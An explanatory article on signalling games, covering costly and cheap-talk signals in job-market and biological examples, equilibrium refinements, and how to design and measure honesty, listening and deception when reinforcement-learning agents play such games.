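# Honest and deceptive signalling among self-interested learning agents

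## What a signalling game is and why learning agents are put into one

A signalling game is a model of communication between two players who know different things. The sender knows a fact that the receiver would like to know, and does something the receiver can observe. The receiver draws what conclusion it can and then acts, and its action affects both players. Economists use these games to study hiring, insurance, advertising and warranties, and biologists use them to study courtship displays and the begging of nestlings. More recently, researchers have had learning algorithms play both roles to find out which signals emerge by trial and error and whether the receiver comes to rely on them, even when the sender would do better if the receiver were mistaken.

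### An applicant and an employer

The textbook case is a job applicant whose ability the employer cannot see. In *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), the applicant is Sally and the employer is Rayco, a company with two positions open. One demands high ability, while the other suits someone of low ability because an able person would get bored and do it badly. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco does not and thinks high and low equally likely.

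Sally is the sender and Rayco the receiver. Her ability is her *type*, the private fact about the sender that the receiver wants to know. Rayco's *prior belief*, which it holds before observing anything, is that she is equally likely to have high or low ability. A *signal* is any observable act or message that Rayco could use to draw a conclusion about her type, such as a remark in the interview or a certificate. *Payoffs* are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Rayco gets 1 if it puts a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 if it puts a low-ability Sally in the undemanding one, and 0 if it mismatches her. It should offer the undemanding job if it has only its prior to go on, because that job is worth 1.5 on average and the demanding one 0.5. If p is the probability it gives to high ability, the demanding job becomes the better offer when p > 3(1 − p), or p > 3/4.

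How far a signal moves p depends on who sends it, and the arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Write π(t) for the prior probability of type t, and q(s | t) for the probability that a sender of type t sends signal s. After seeing s, the receiver should believe in type t with probability

P(t | s) = π(t) q(s | t) / Σ π(t′) q(s | t′),

where the sum runs over all the types t′ there are. Suppose that every high-ability applicant holds a certain certificate and that one in three low-ability applicants holds it too. Then P(high | certificate) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 3/4, and Rayco is exactly on the fence. If no low-ability applicant holds it, the probability is 1. If all of them do, it is 1/2, and Rayco has learned nothing. The certificate is the same piece of paper each time; its meaning lies in who turns up with it.

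An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player could gain by changing only its own, and the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In a *separating equilibrium* each type sends a different signal, so the signal reveals the type. In a *pooling equilibrium* all types send the same signal, so it reveals nothing about the type. In a *semi-separating equilibrium* some types mix between signals, as when a low-ability applicant imitates a high-ability one some of the time, so the signal only partly reveals the type.

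The rule does not apply to a signal that nobody sends, because the formula then divides zero by zero, so the receiver may believe anything about such a signal. For example, all applicants may skip a certificate because they expect Rayco to ignore it, and Rayco then never meets a certificate holder who could prove it wrong. Because these untested beliefs can vary so freely, signalling games typically have many equilibria, often a continuum of them. Sobel (2007) concludes in *Signaling Games* that equilibrium theory without further restrictions yields few clear predictions.

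### Why not everybody sends the good signal

Suppose now that the demanding job pays better, and that Sally wants it whatever her ability. If a certificate would get her the job, a low-ability Sally has as much reason to want the certificate as a high-ability one. A low-ability Sally who gets it is engaging in *mimicry*, which means sending another type's signal so that the receiver treats the sender as that type. But if everybody holds the certificate, Rayco can't use it to judge ability and will ignore it, and then nobody has a reason to hold it. The puzzle, then, is why informative signals exist at all if every type would benefit from sending them.

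Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, argued that a signal can distinguish able applicants only if it is easier for them to acquire. Employers offer the same wage to everyone who looks the same on paper, so if education were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would get the same amount and employers could not tell them apart. If able people find education easier, there can be a level that is worthwhile only for them, even when education makes no one more productive. Spence used "signal" only for attributes that applicants can alter, and called those they cannot choose, such as sex and age, "indices".

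Whether a type sends a signal depends on the cost relative to the gain, and the gain, like the cost, can differ by type. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers for this case, the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, while the undemanding job is worth 0 to her if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. If we add a certificate that costs either type 1.5, and Rayco gives the demanding job only to those who hold it, a high-ability Sally nets 0.5 with the certificate and 0 without it, so she buys it. A low-ability Sally nets 0.5 with it and 1 without it, so she doesn't. At a price of 0.8 both types would buy it, and at 2.5 neither would.

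Two years after Spence's article, Zahavi (1975) made a parallel argument about animals in *Mate Selection*. A peacock's tail makes him conspicuous to predators and hampers his escape, so only a high-quality male can carry a large one and survive. A peahen who prefers large tails is therefore choosing among males who cannot be faking their quality. Zahavi offered the tail and his other cases as illustrations, not proof. Biologists have since disputed that an honest animal must handicap itself. On the later view, signals stay honest because of what a cheat would lose by sending them, and an honest sender may lose little or nothing.

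### When talk is free

Messages are often free to send. They are called *cheap talk* when they also bind nobody and cannot be checked. A *costly signal* requires the sender to give something up, and how much usually depends on the sender's type. In Sobel's examples, a message left on an old friend's phone is close to cheap talk, while a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic costs the manufacturer a fee and may damage the celebrity's reputation.

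When imitation carries no penalty, whether a message can be trusted depends on whether anyone wants to imitate, and so on how far the two players want the same thing. The table below gives three versions of Sally's payoffs, with Rayco's unchanged. The shared and mixed versions are Farrell and Rabin's. The opposed version adds numbers to a case they describe only in words, in which able people want to take it easy in the undemanding job and less able people want the salary of the demanding one.

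| Sally's ability | Job she gets | Rayco's payoff | Sally's payoff, shared interests | Sally's payoff, mixed interests | Sally's payoff, opposed interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| High | Undemanding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low | Demanding | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Low | Undemanding | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With shared interests, Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, since a successful lie would get her a job she dislikes. The choice of words is arbitrary. Farrell and Rabin remark that she could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco knew the code. There is also a *babbling* equilibrium, in which she says things unrelated to her ability and Rayco ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium, because there is nothing to gain from talking sense to someone who isn't listening or from listening to noise.

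With mixed interests, the two players agree on which job a high-ability Sally should get but disagree about a low-ability one. Communication then fails because both types would say whatever gets them the demanding job. Rayco's belief therefore stays at 1/2, and it offers everyone the undemanding job. A high-ability Sally gets 0 instead of the 2 she would get if Rayco believed the truth, and Rayco averages 1.5 instead of 2. A low-ability Sally gets 1, the same as if lying were impossible, so her incentive to lie hurts Rayco and the high-ability type without benefiting her.

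When Sally's and Rayco's interests are opposed, each type of Sally wants Rayco to mistake her for the other. If some message made Rayco more likely to give her the demanding job, only a low-ability Sally would send it. Rayco would know this and give her the undemanding job, so babbling is again the only equilibrium.

Misalignment also comes in degrees. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender whose private information is a point on a scale. They proved that in equilibrium the sender's report reveals only a range containing the truth, and that communication can be more informative the closer the two players' preferences are. Suppose Sally wants Rayco to overrate her ability by some amount b. Precise claims cannot be credible, because she could exaggerate further to offset any discount Rayco applied. But if Rayco recognises only a few broad ranges,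 claiming the next one up may exaggerate her ability by more than she wants. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out the case where the hidden fact is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and both players' losses grow with the square of the distance from what they want. There can then be at most three ranges when b is 0.05, and two when b is 0.1. At 0.25, only babbling is possible. Interests are therefore *partly misaligned* when the players agree about some types and not others, or when they want slightly different responses to every type.

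### Players that learn

The reasoning so far assumes that players can work out each other's incentives, but Spence pictured the job market as a loop. An employer hires people, finds out how productive those with various credentials are, and revises its beliefs and wage offers, which changes the credentials that the next applicants acquire. He called this a learning process, and he looked for the points where it settles to avoid "studying a system in a continual state of flux".

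Experiments with learning agents study the flux. They also give the experimenter an advantage that nobody has with real job markets or real peacocks. The experimenter's own program assigns the types, so it is possible to set every signal beside the truth, alter a single payoff and run the whole history again. (Whether a false signal then counts as deception is a further matter, and needs a test fixed in advance.)

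The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error. An agent has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It acts, receives a number called the *reward*, which in a signalling game is its payoff, and adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. It also needs *exploration*, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best, because otherwise it would never find out what reward they bring. In a signalling game, exploration also produces occasional unexpected signals, which test beliefs that might otherwise go untested.

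*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple signalling game in which the players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each fact it might observe, and each urn starts with one ball for every signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for every act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, sends the signal or performs the act it represents, and puts the ball back. If the round succeeds, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. With two signals, the probability of drawing the successful one rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success and to 3/4 after two.

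Such learners start without a shared code. Farrell and Rabin dismiss babbling as absurd in the shared-interest case, but their reason is that people who share a language start from the usual meanings of words and ask only whether to believe them. In Garrido-Merchán's smallest example, the sender sees one of two equally likely states, A or B, and both players earn 1 if the receiver's act matches it. Guessing earns them 0.5 each on average, and a two-symbol code earns them 1. The same code with its symbols swapped works equally well, so separate training runs will generally produce incompatible codes. Babbling also remains an equilibrium, so an experimenter who finds at the end of training that the receiver ignores every message cannot conclude from this alone that the algorithm failed or that the players' interests were too far apart.

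Both players also change at the same time. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner can correctly treat the other player as part of a fixed environment only if that player isn't learning too. For example, a receiver may learn from earlier applicants to trust a certificate. That trust gives later applicants a reason to imitate the certificate, and once they do, what the receiver learned is out of date.

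Finally, learning agents may fail to reach a stable outcome even when one exists. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four learning algorithms on small signalling games. The results depended on whether an equilibrium was *strict*, meaning that any player who alone changed its behaviour would do worse. When a game had a single separating equilibrium and it was strict, all four algorithms reliably found it. When the only equilibrium was semi-separating, three algorithms failed to reach it, and the fourth succeeded only partly or from some starting points.

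Rayco's certificate suggests why. If one in three low-ability applicants holds it, Rayco's belief is exactly 3/4, and the two jobs are worth the same to it. If its hiring habits then drift, it loses no reward, so nothing in its own experience corrects the drift.

Conflict of interest adds another difficulty. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning never reaches an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game when the sender's and receiver's preferences are misaligned. Yet Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulated cheap talk between two reinforcement learners and found that a substantial amount of information got through. The two results need not contradict each other, since a code that never settles may still carry information.

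Equilibrium analysis can give a wrong picture of how learning agents behave, even in models meant to explain honesty. Biologists use the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which one animal may signal its need to another that can help it, to show how honest signalling could emerge. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained reinforcement learners on this game in *Maynard Smith revisited*, and in most cases the agents adopted different behaviour from that in the model's original derivation.

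## Writing down the game and solving it before training

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi could report that their agents departed from the original analysis of the Sir Philip Sidney game because they had that analysis to compare against. An experimenter who trains agents on an unsolved game can't tell a surprising result from an expected one. Suppose two agents play a hiring game until their behaviour stops changing, and a quarter of the low-ability senders end up buying the certificate that every high-ability sender buys. Under some payoffs, this is the only equilibrium in which anyone buys a certificate, but an observer who hadn't solved the game might call it deception or blame the learning algorithm for failing to reach honesty.

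Before training any agents, Sahitaj and colleagues generated candidate games, classified each by its equilibria, and kept only those with equilibria of the intended kind. They counted a run as a success if it ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium of its game. When all types pooled on one signal, the measurement excluded the receiver's response to the unused signal, because many responses would have done equally well.

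### What the designer has to fix

The table lists the parts of a signalling game and what each one is in Spence's job market model, which is simple enough to solve by hand.

| Ingredient | Spence's job market |
|---|---|
| Types and their frequencies | Low workers, who produce 1, make up a share q of applicants; high workers, who produce 2, make up the rest |
| Signals | Any level of education y, from 0 upwards |
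| Price of a signal for each type | y for a low worker, y/2 for a high worker |
| Receiver's actions | Any wage w |
| Sender's payoff | The wage minus the price of the education |
| Receiver's payoff | −(w − productivity)² |
| Who sees what | The worker knows its own type; the employer sees only y |

Spence assumed that the employer (the receiver) pays each worker what it expects that worker to produce. A learning agent needs a reward that leads it to do so. "Output minus wage" won't work, because a lone employer with that reward would pay as little as it could. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of MIT course slides, uses the squared error in the table, which is smallest on average when the wage equals expected productivity. Alternatively, in the version of the model that Noldeke and van Damme (1990) describe, two firms bid for each worker and drive the wage up to what they expect the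 worker to produce.

Information that looks irrelevant can change the outcome if the receiver sees it. Spence let the employer also see each applicant's sex, and assumed that men and women had the same mix of abilities and the same education costs. The employer could still end up requiring 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. Both requirements would be consistent with what the employer observes, because it learns nothing about women from how men respond to their requirement. A high-productivity man would then net 1.45 and an equally productive woman 1.05. The same kind of split may appear in an experiment if the receiver can see an agent's identification number.

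### Solving the job market

Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education is a high worker and that everyone else is a low one. It pays 2 to those who reach y* and 1 to those who don't. Education is costly to the worker and raises the wage only at y*, so every worker chooses either 0 or y*.

- A low worker gets 1 at zero and 2 − y* at y*, and so stays at zero if y* ≥ 1.
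- A high worker gets 1 at zero and 2 − y*/2 at y*, and so buys if y* ≤ 2.

For any requirement from 1 to 2, both types act as the employer expected, so its belief is correct. If it required only 0.8, low workers would buy education too, and the employer would find that some of its educated workers produce 1. If it required 2.5, nobody would buy education.

The employer learns the same thing in all these separating equilibria, so any education beyond 1 is wasted. A high worker nets 1.5 when the requirement is 1, but only 1.25 when it is 1.5 and 1 when it is 2. Economists call the separating equilibrium with the least education, here y = 1, the *Riley outcome*, after John Riley.

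Sobel gives a procedure for finding the separating equilibrium with the least signalling for any number of types. The lowest type chooses the signal it would like best if the receiver already knew its type. Each higher type then chooses the signal it likes best among those that the type just below would not want to copy. For example, suppose Spence's market has a third worker, who produces 3 and pays y/3 for education level y. The middle worker nets 1.5 at y = 1 and would net 3 − y/2 by passing for the top worker, so the top worker needs y = 3 to remove the middle worker's incentive to copy.

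In the Riley outcome, the behaviour of low workers can drift when the workers are learning agents, because at y = 1 a low worker nets 1 whether or not it copies the high workers. An experimenter who offers a fixed menu of levels can remove this tie by leaving out 1 and including 1.1. A low worker then nets 0.9 by copying and still nets 1 by staying at zero.

Separation is not necessarily good for the workers. If there were no education to buy, the employer would pay everyone the average product,

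q × 1 + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q.

Low workers always prefer this pooled wage of 2 − q to the 1 they get under separation. High workers net 1.5 in the Riley outcome, so they prefer separation only if q is more than one half. When 80% of applicants are low workers, the pooled wage is 1.2 and separation leaves a high worker 0.3 better off. When only 20% are, the pooled wage is 1.8 and separation leaves a high worker 0.3 worse off. High workers can't opt out of separation even then, because one who skips education looks like a low worker and earns 1.

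The two conditions for separation do not depend on the share q, so an experimenter can vary q to change how much high workers gain or lose from an honest system without changing which separating equilibria exist. The share also sets a benchmark for the employer, as receiver. If its loss is squared error, it loses an average of q(1 − q) per worker when it learns nothing and 0 when the types separate.

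### The difference in price

To see what separates the two types of worker, suppose education costs a low worker c_L per unit and a high worker c_H. The same two comparisons show that the types separate for any education requirement from 1/c_L to 1/c_H. In the Riley outcome, the high worker gets 1/c_L units of education at a total cost of c_H/c_L.

That cost depends only on the ratio of the two workers' prices for education. If education becomes ten times more expensive for everyone, the range shrinks from between 1 and 2 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the high worker still pays 0.5. If it becomes cheaper for high workers alone, at y/4, they pay 0.25. As their price approaches zero, an honest signal costs them almost nothing and still works, because a low worker would have to pay 1 to fake it. The signal separates the types because their prices differ, and a high price that was the same for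 both would not separate them.

The general form of this idea is the *single-crossing condition*. Write U(t, s, a) for the payoff of a sender of type t who sends signal s and receives response a. Sobel's statement is that, for any higher signal s′ > s and any higher type t′ > t,

if U(t, s, a) ≤ U(t, s′, a′), then U(t′, s, a) < U(t′, s′, a′).

In words, if some type is willing to send a higher signal to get a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to do so. In Spence's market, a low-type worker needs a wage rise of 1 to accept each extra unit of education, while a high-type worker needs only 1/2. On a graph of wages against education, the lines along which each type is equally well off have slopes of 1 and 1/2, so a line for one type crosses a line for the other only once. In equilibrium, therefore, a higher type never sends a lower signal than a lower type does.

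The condition concerns the trade-off between signal and response, so it can be satisfied if senders differ in what they gain from the response, as they did when Sally's certificate worked, or in what they give up to send the signal.

### Beliefs about signals that nobody sends

When the requirement is 1.5, nobody buys 1.2 units. The employer still needs a plan for an applicant with 1.2, because workers' choices depend partly on that plan. If the employer would pay such an applicant 2, high workers would buy only 1.2 units.

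Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what the employer believes about an applicant with an unexpected level of education, but the standard solution concept, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, requires the employer's response to be the best one for some belief. Spence's employer can therefore offer such an applicant any wage from 1 to 2. It can't threaten to pay nothing, because no belief about the worker would make that its best wage. A low worker therefore nets at least 1 in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, so if low workers in an experiment average less than 1, the agents are not in one.

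The game has many other equilibria. Suppose half the applicants are low workers. If the employer ignores education, nobody buys any. If it assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units is a low worker, everybody buys 0.4, because a worker without it would earn 1 instead of 1.5. Spence drew attention to such equilibria, where a job has a firm entry requirement that gives the employer no information about applicants' ability. They exist for any requirement up to 1 − q. Between 0.5 and 1 there are also semi-separating equilibria. At 0.75, all the high workers and one in three of the low ones buy, and the wage is 1.75, so a low worker nets 1 with or without the education.

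| Education bought | By whom | Wage with it | Low worker nets | High worker nets | Employer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody buys | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Everyone | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | All high workers, a third of low ones | 1.75 | 1 | 1.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | High workers only | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.6 | High workers only | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |

All five rows are equilibria of the same game with the same payoffs, so two training runs that end in different rows may both have worked correctly.

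Some of the beliefs behind these rows are hard to defend. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for them, the *Intuitive Criterion*, which considers a signal that nobody sends in a given equilibrium. The test rules out every type that would do worse by sending the signal than it does in equilibrium, even if the receiver gave the most favourable response that any belief could justify. It then assumes that the receiver believes the sender is one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails if one of those types would then be sure to gain by sending the signal.

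This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody buys education and everyone earns 1.5. If a worker buys 0.7 units, the highest wage it could hope for is 2. A low worker would net only 1.3 at that wage, less than the 1.5 it gets without education, so the employer should infer that the worker is high and pay 2. A high worker would then net 1.65 by buying 0.7 units, which is more than the 1.5 it earns in the equilibrium.

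The two equilibria with requirements of 0.75 and 1.6 fail once we consider a worker who buys 1.1 units. A low worker would net at most 0.9 by doing so, less than the 1 it gets in either equilibrium, while a high worker would net 1.45. A worker who buys 1 unit rules out the equilibrium where everyone buys 0.4 in the same way. Only the Riley outcome survives. A high worker would have to pay more for any level above 1 than it pays now. At any level below 1, a low worker could still hope to gain, so the employer may still suspect that a worker who chooses such a level is low.

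How much weight the test deserves is disputed. Wolitzky describes its logic as an implicit speech in which the sender tells the receiver to believe that the signal comes from a type with a reason to send it. He also reports an objection known as the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the speeches ought to be part of the game. The test also no longer singles out the Riley outcome when there are three or more types. A low worker is harder to rule out because it might hope to pass for the top type, while a middle worker who deviates can count only on the middle wage. A stricter test called D1 does single out the Riley outcome. Under D1, the receiver rules out a type if some other type would gain from the signal under every response that would make the first type willing to send it.

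Sobel points to the odder consequence that the Riley outcome depends on which types exist, not on how common they are. If one applicant in a hundred is a low worker, everyone could earn 1.99 without education. The Intuitive Criterion rules out that equilibrium because a worker could deviate by getting 0.015 units of education, and it leaves only the outcome where high workers net 1.5. If there were no low workers, high workers would earn 2 without education. Sobel accepts that with two types, pooling may be the more plausible prediction when low workers are very rare.

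A learning receiver's response to an unexpected signal depends on which types happened to try it while exploring, not on reasoning about what the signal must mean. Wolitzky mentions economists who derive restrictions on beliefs from such a learning process, and so avoid the Stiglitz critique. For an experimenter, the Intuitive Criterion is best used to label the equilibria that would survive careful reasoning, but where a given algorithm settles depends on its learning rule.

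### When the best type stays silent

When the receiver has another source of information, the best types can skip a signal that middling types send, even though single crossing makes it natural to expect more signalling from better types. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this *countersignalling* in *Too cool for school*.

In their example, low, medium and high workers produce 400, 700 and 900, and there are as many low workers as high ones. Medium and high workers have good school grades and can mention them for free, while a low worker who lies about grades risks getting caught. The interviewer also hears from a former boss, who always recommends high workers, never recommends low ones, and recommends medium ones half the time. Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium workers mention their grades. A medium worker then earns 700 by mentioning them and an average of 650 by keeping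 quiet, which brings 900 or 400 with equal chances. A high worker earns 900 by keeping quiet, because the recommendation is certain, and only 700 by mentioning grades. Low workers also keep quiet if lying costs them at least 300.

The recommendation need not be perfect. If it is wrong for a quarter of the high and low workers, a high worker who stays silent still expects 712.5, and a medium one still expects 650. But the sender must not know the recommendation. If the sender does know it, the extra information only changes the prior, and the ordinary analysis applies.

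People can learn to countersignal. Feltovich and colleagues had subjects play two games that differed only in whether the receiver had the extra information. Play was almost the same in both at first, but by the end high types countersignalled often in the game with the extra information and almost never in the other. If an experimenter gives the receiver noisy information about the trait and scores honesty by how strongly signals rise with ability, they could mark a fully learned equilibrium as a failure.

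### Faults to catch before training

Some games can't produce informative signals however well the agents learn. The simplest case is a trait that never varies: if every sender is a high worker, Bayes' rule returns the prior after every signal. A signal is also useless to the receiver if the trait varies but never changes the receiver's best action. If Rayco earned 3 from the undemanding job whatever Sally's ability, it would offer that job to everyone, with or without a certificate.

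Another fault is a signal that costs every type the same when it also benefits every type the same. Suppose education costs both of Spence's workers y. Low workers stay out only if y* is at least 1, and high workers buy only if it is at most 1. At exactly 1 both types are indifferent, so neither has a reason to choose differently from the other. Workers may still signal in such a game. As Spence noted, everyone may buy the same amount, up to 1 − q, for fear of being taken for a low worker. An experimenter would see senders paying for signals and losing wages whenever they stopped, even though the signals carried no information.

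The set of available signals can also prevent separation. Spence imagined education that comes only in lumps of one or three units. Three units would cost a high worker 1.5 for a wage rise of 1, and one unit would cost a low worker no more than the worker would gain by copying. In the market with three workers, the top worker needs 3 units to be distinguished from the others, so capping the scale at 2 also makes full separation impossible.

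A designer can also make the opposite mistake and build honesty into the payoffs. In one of Sahitaj and colleagues' games, the sender earns 1.5 for sending the signal that matches its type, plus 1 if the receiver identifies the type correctly. The sender does better to send the matching signal even if the receiver misreads every signal. Such a game is useful for checking that the code works, but honest signals in it are not evidence that honesty can persist when the agents' interests conflict.

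Finally, the payoffs may allow no separating equilibrium. Four of Sahitaj and colleagues' seven families of games had none, by design. This can also easily happen by accident, for example if Spence's scale of education is replaced with a single certificate that costs a low worker 0.8 and a high worker 0.4, and half the applicants are low workers. The certificate costs low workers more, as it should, but they would still pay 0.8 to raise their wage by 1, so full separation fails. If all the high workers buy the certificate, low workers join in until its wage falls to 1.8, where copying gains them nothing. At that wage, one in five certificate holders is a low worker, so exactly a quarter of low workers buy.

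With two types and two signals, the check takes minutes. Only two of the sender's strategies separate the types, and for each one the designer works out the receiver's best response and checks whether either type would prefer to switch signals. To make full honesty possible here, the designer must raise the low worker's price above 1, but a designer who wants to study imitation can keep the prices and record 25% as the prediction.

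## Deciding in advance what counts as informative, honest and deceptive

An experimenter who predicts that a quarter of the low-ability senders will buy a certificate still has to decide how to classify those purchases. The word "deception" combines four questions: whether the signal depends on the sender's type, whether the receiver responds to it, whether the receiver's belief ends up closer to the truth, and whether the sender gains from an error it caused. The answers can differ within a single run, so each question needs its own measure. These measures need to be chosen before training, because anyone who searches through enough recorded rounds will find some that look like lies.

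### How much a signal reveals

Suppose high and low types are equally likely, every high type sends a signal, and half the low types imitate them. Three quarters of all senders then send the signal, and two thirds of those are high types, so a receiver that sees the signal and applies Bayes' rule should assign probability 2/3 to the high type. A sender that stays silent is certainly a low type. Spence's job market model has an equilibrium with these proportions, in which the signal is two thirds of a unit of education.

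*Mutual information* measures how strongly type and signal depend on each other. It compares how often each pair of type and signal occurs with how often the pair would occur if the two were unrelated:

I(T; S) = Σ P(t, s) log₂ [P(t, s) / (P(t) P(s))].

| Sender | Share of all senders | Share if type and signal were unrelated | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High type, signals | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 × log₂(4/3) = 0.21 |
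| Low type, signals | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 × log₂(2/3) = −0.15 |
| Low type, stays silent | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 × log₂(2) = 0.25 |

The total is about 0.31 bits. A signal unrelated to the type would carry 0 bits, and one that fully revealed the type would carry 1, so this signal removes less than a third of the receiver's uncertainty.

Mutual information does not depend on what a signal is supposed to mean. If every high type said "low" and every low type said "high", the messages would still carry the full bit. To call a sender honest, the experimenter needs a meaning fixed independently of how the sender behaves in the test. The experimenter can assign that meaning or take it from an earlier phase of training in which both agents benefited when the receiver knew the truth.

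### Messages that change nothing

A receiver may have good reason to ignore an informative signal. Rayco and Spence's employer both get 0.31 bits from the signals they see. Rayco offers the demanding job only if it thinks the probability of high ability is above 3/4, so a certificate that raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3 doesn't change its decision. Spence's employer can adjust the wage by any amount, so it pays workers 1.67 with the education and 1 without it.

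Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms *positive signalling* and *positive listening* in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if the messages it receives change its behaviour. The paper's experiments produced signalling with almost no listening, although one would expect agents to signal only if others listen.

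Two agents played games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' acts. Every round had new random payoffs, which both agents could see, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. They exchanged free messages and then acted at the same time. After training, an agent's message predicted its own next act, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans. In games with two acts, the mutual information between message and act was 0.20 nats (about 0.29 bits), compared with almost 0 for random messages.

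Lowe and colleagues then trained agents on a scrambled channel, which replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. The messages that agents sent could no longer influence anyone, but they predicted the agents' acts as well as before, again scoring 0.20, and rewards hardly changed. The correlation arose because the same network layers fed both the choice of act and the choice of message, so features that separated situations by the best act also separated them by message. It appeared even when the message output received no training, and fell to 0.03 when a separate network produced the messages. Listeners had little use for the messages anyway, because they could predict the other agent's act about as well from the visible payoffs.

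In a game with a hidden type, the receiver can't work out the answer from the payoffs. But the same artefact could still arise if the network that chooses a sender's signal also chooses its other actions, so a control with scrambled signals is worth running.

The direct test of listening is to alter a message and watch the response. The experimenter freezes both agents, holds everything else the receiver observes constant, gives it each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its acts change. Lowe and colleagues turn these changes into a score, the *causal influence of communication*, by calculating the mutual information between message and act within each game and then averaging over games. In 89% of games with two acts, and in 99.9% of games with eight, the score was within 2% of its value for a message with no effect. (That value is 1.39 for the two-act games in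 the published results, although the printed formula would put it at 0, so a score of 1.4 there means almost no influence.)

The calculation needs to treat each game separately. Suppose the payoffs make the first act the best reply to "I will take the first act" in half the games, and the second act the best reply in the other half. If the experimenter pools the games, a listener that relies on every message will seem to ignore them all.

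Cutting off the channel is a weaker test, because a network may fail when a familiar input goes blank, even if that input carried no information. Comparing agents trained with and without a channel also has a problem, because the channel's extra capacity may help an agent learn without carrying any communication (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*). In a hiring experiment, it is better to show the employer the same applicant with and without the education. Removing the education lowers the wage by 0.67 in the example.

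### Who is misled and who gains

A belief is more accurate the more probability it gives to the true type, so one measure of a signal's effect is the change in the logarithm of that probability. In the example, a high type's signal raises the probability of the truth from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.42 bits. A low type's silence raises it from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. An imitator's signal lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of 0.58 bits. The average change over all senders is 0.31 bits, which is the mutual information. Mutual information is never negative, so a receiver that interprets signals correctly never loses accuracy on average, and an experimenter has to look for misleading signals case by case.

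| Low types that imitate | Belief in "high" after the signal | Mutual information (bits) | Effect of one imitation on accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.91 | 0.76 | −2.46 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.58 |
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The rarer imitation is, the more each case misleads. When every low type imitates, the signal misleads nobody.

These figures assume that the receiver knows how common imitation is, but a learner's estimate may be out of date. If it has met only honest senders and is certain that every certificate holder is a high type, it will assign probability 0 to the truth when it meets its first imitator. An experimenter should therefore measure the receiver's own belief where possible. This is easy with Spence's employer, because once it has learned to minimise squared error, the wage it offers minus 1 is the probability it assigns to "high".

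Whether the imitator gains depends on what its payoff is compared with. It earns 1.67, pays 0.67 for its education and nets 1. If the employer had known its type, it would have netted 0.33 with the same education, so the employer's error is worth 0.67 to it. But a type that mixes between signals in equilibrium does equally well with either, so the imitator would also have netted 1 without education and gains nothing extra by imitating. This comparison with the sender's other options shows whether learning will favour the behaviour.

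### Functional definitions

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Many animals that mislead others probably have no such intentions, so researchers who study animal signals instead required that the sender benefit. The philosopher Brian Skyrms formalized this idea in 2010. By his definition, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misinforming signal deceives if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense, relative to the payoffs each would get if the receiver knew the truth.

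Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but think the detailed definition counts too many signals as misleading. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and a player lifts the third and finds it empty. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the ball is actually under the second, a false state has become more probable, even though the player has only learned something true. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

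Fallis and Lewis also want to exclude accidents from deception. In one of their games, a signal leads the receiver to give the wrong state a probability of 2/3. The sender earns 4, and would have earned 0 from a fully informed receiver, so the signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. But an uninformative signal would have earned 12. The sender averages 4.5 in that state, so a process that favours above-average signals would gradually eliminate the misleading one. For Fallis and Lewis, a misleading signal is deceptive if something explains why the sender keeps using it, for example that it belongs to an equilibrium or that learning strengthens it. They don't require the receiver to lose, since people sometimes deceive others to help them.

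Mimicry poses a difficulty for this account. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once the males' responses reflect how common the predators are, a flash shows only that a female of one genus or the other is present, and it raises the probability of each by the same factor. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash was deceptive when the mimicry began but no longer is.

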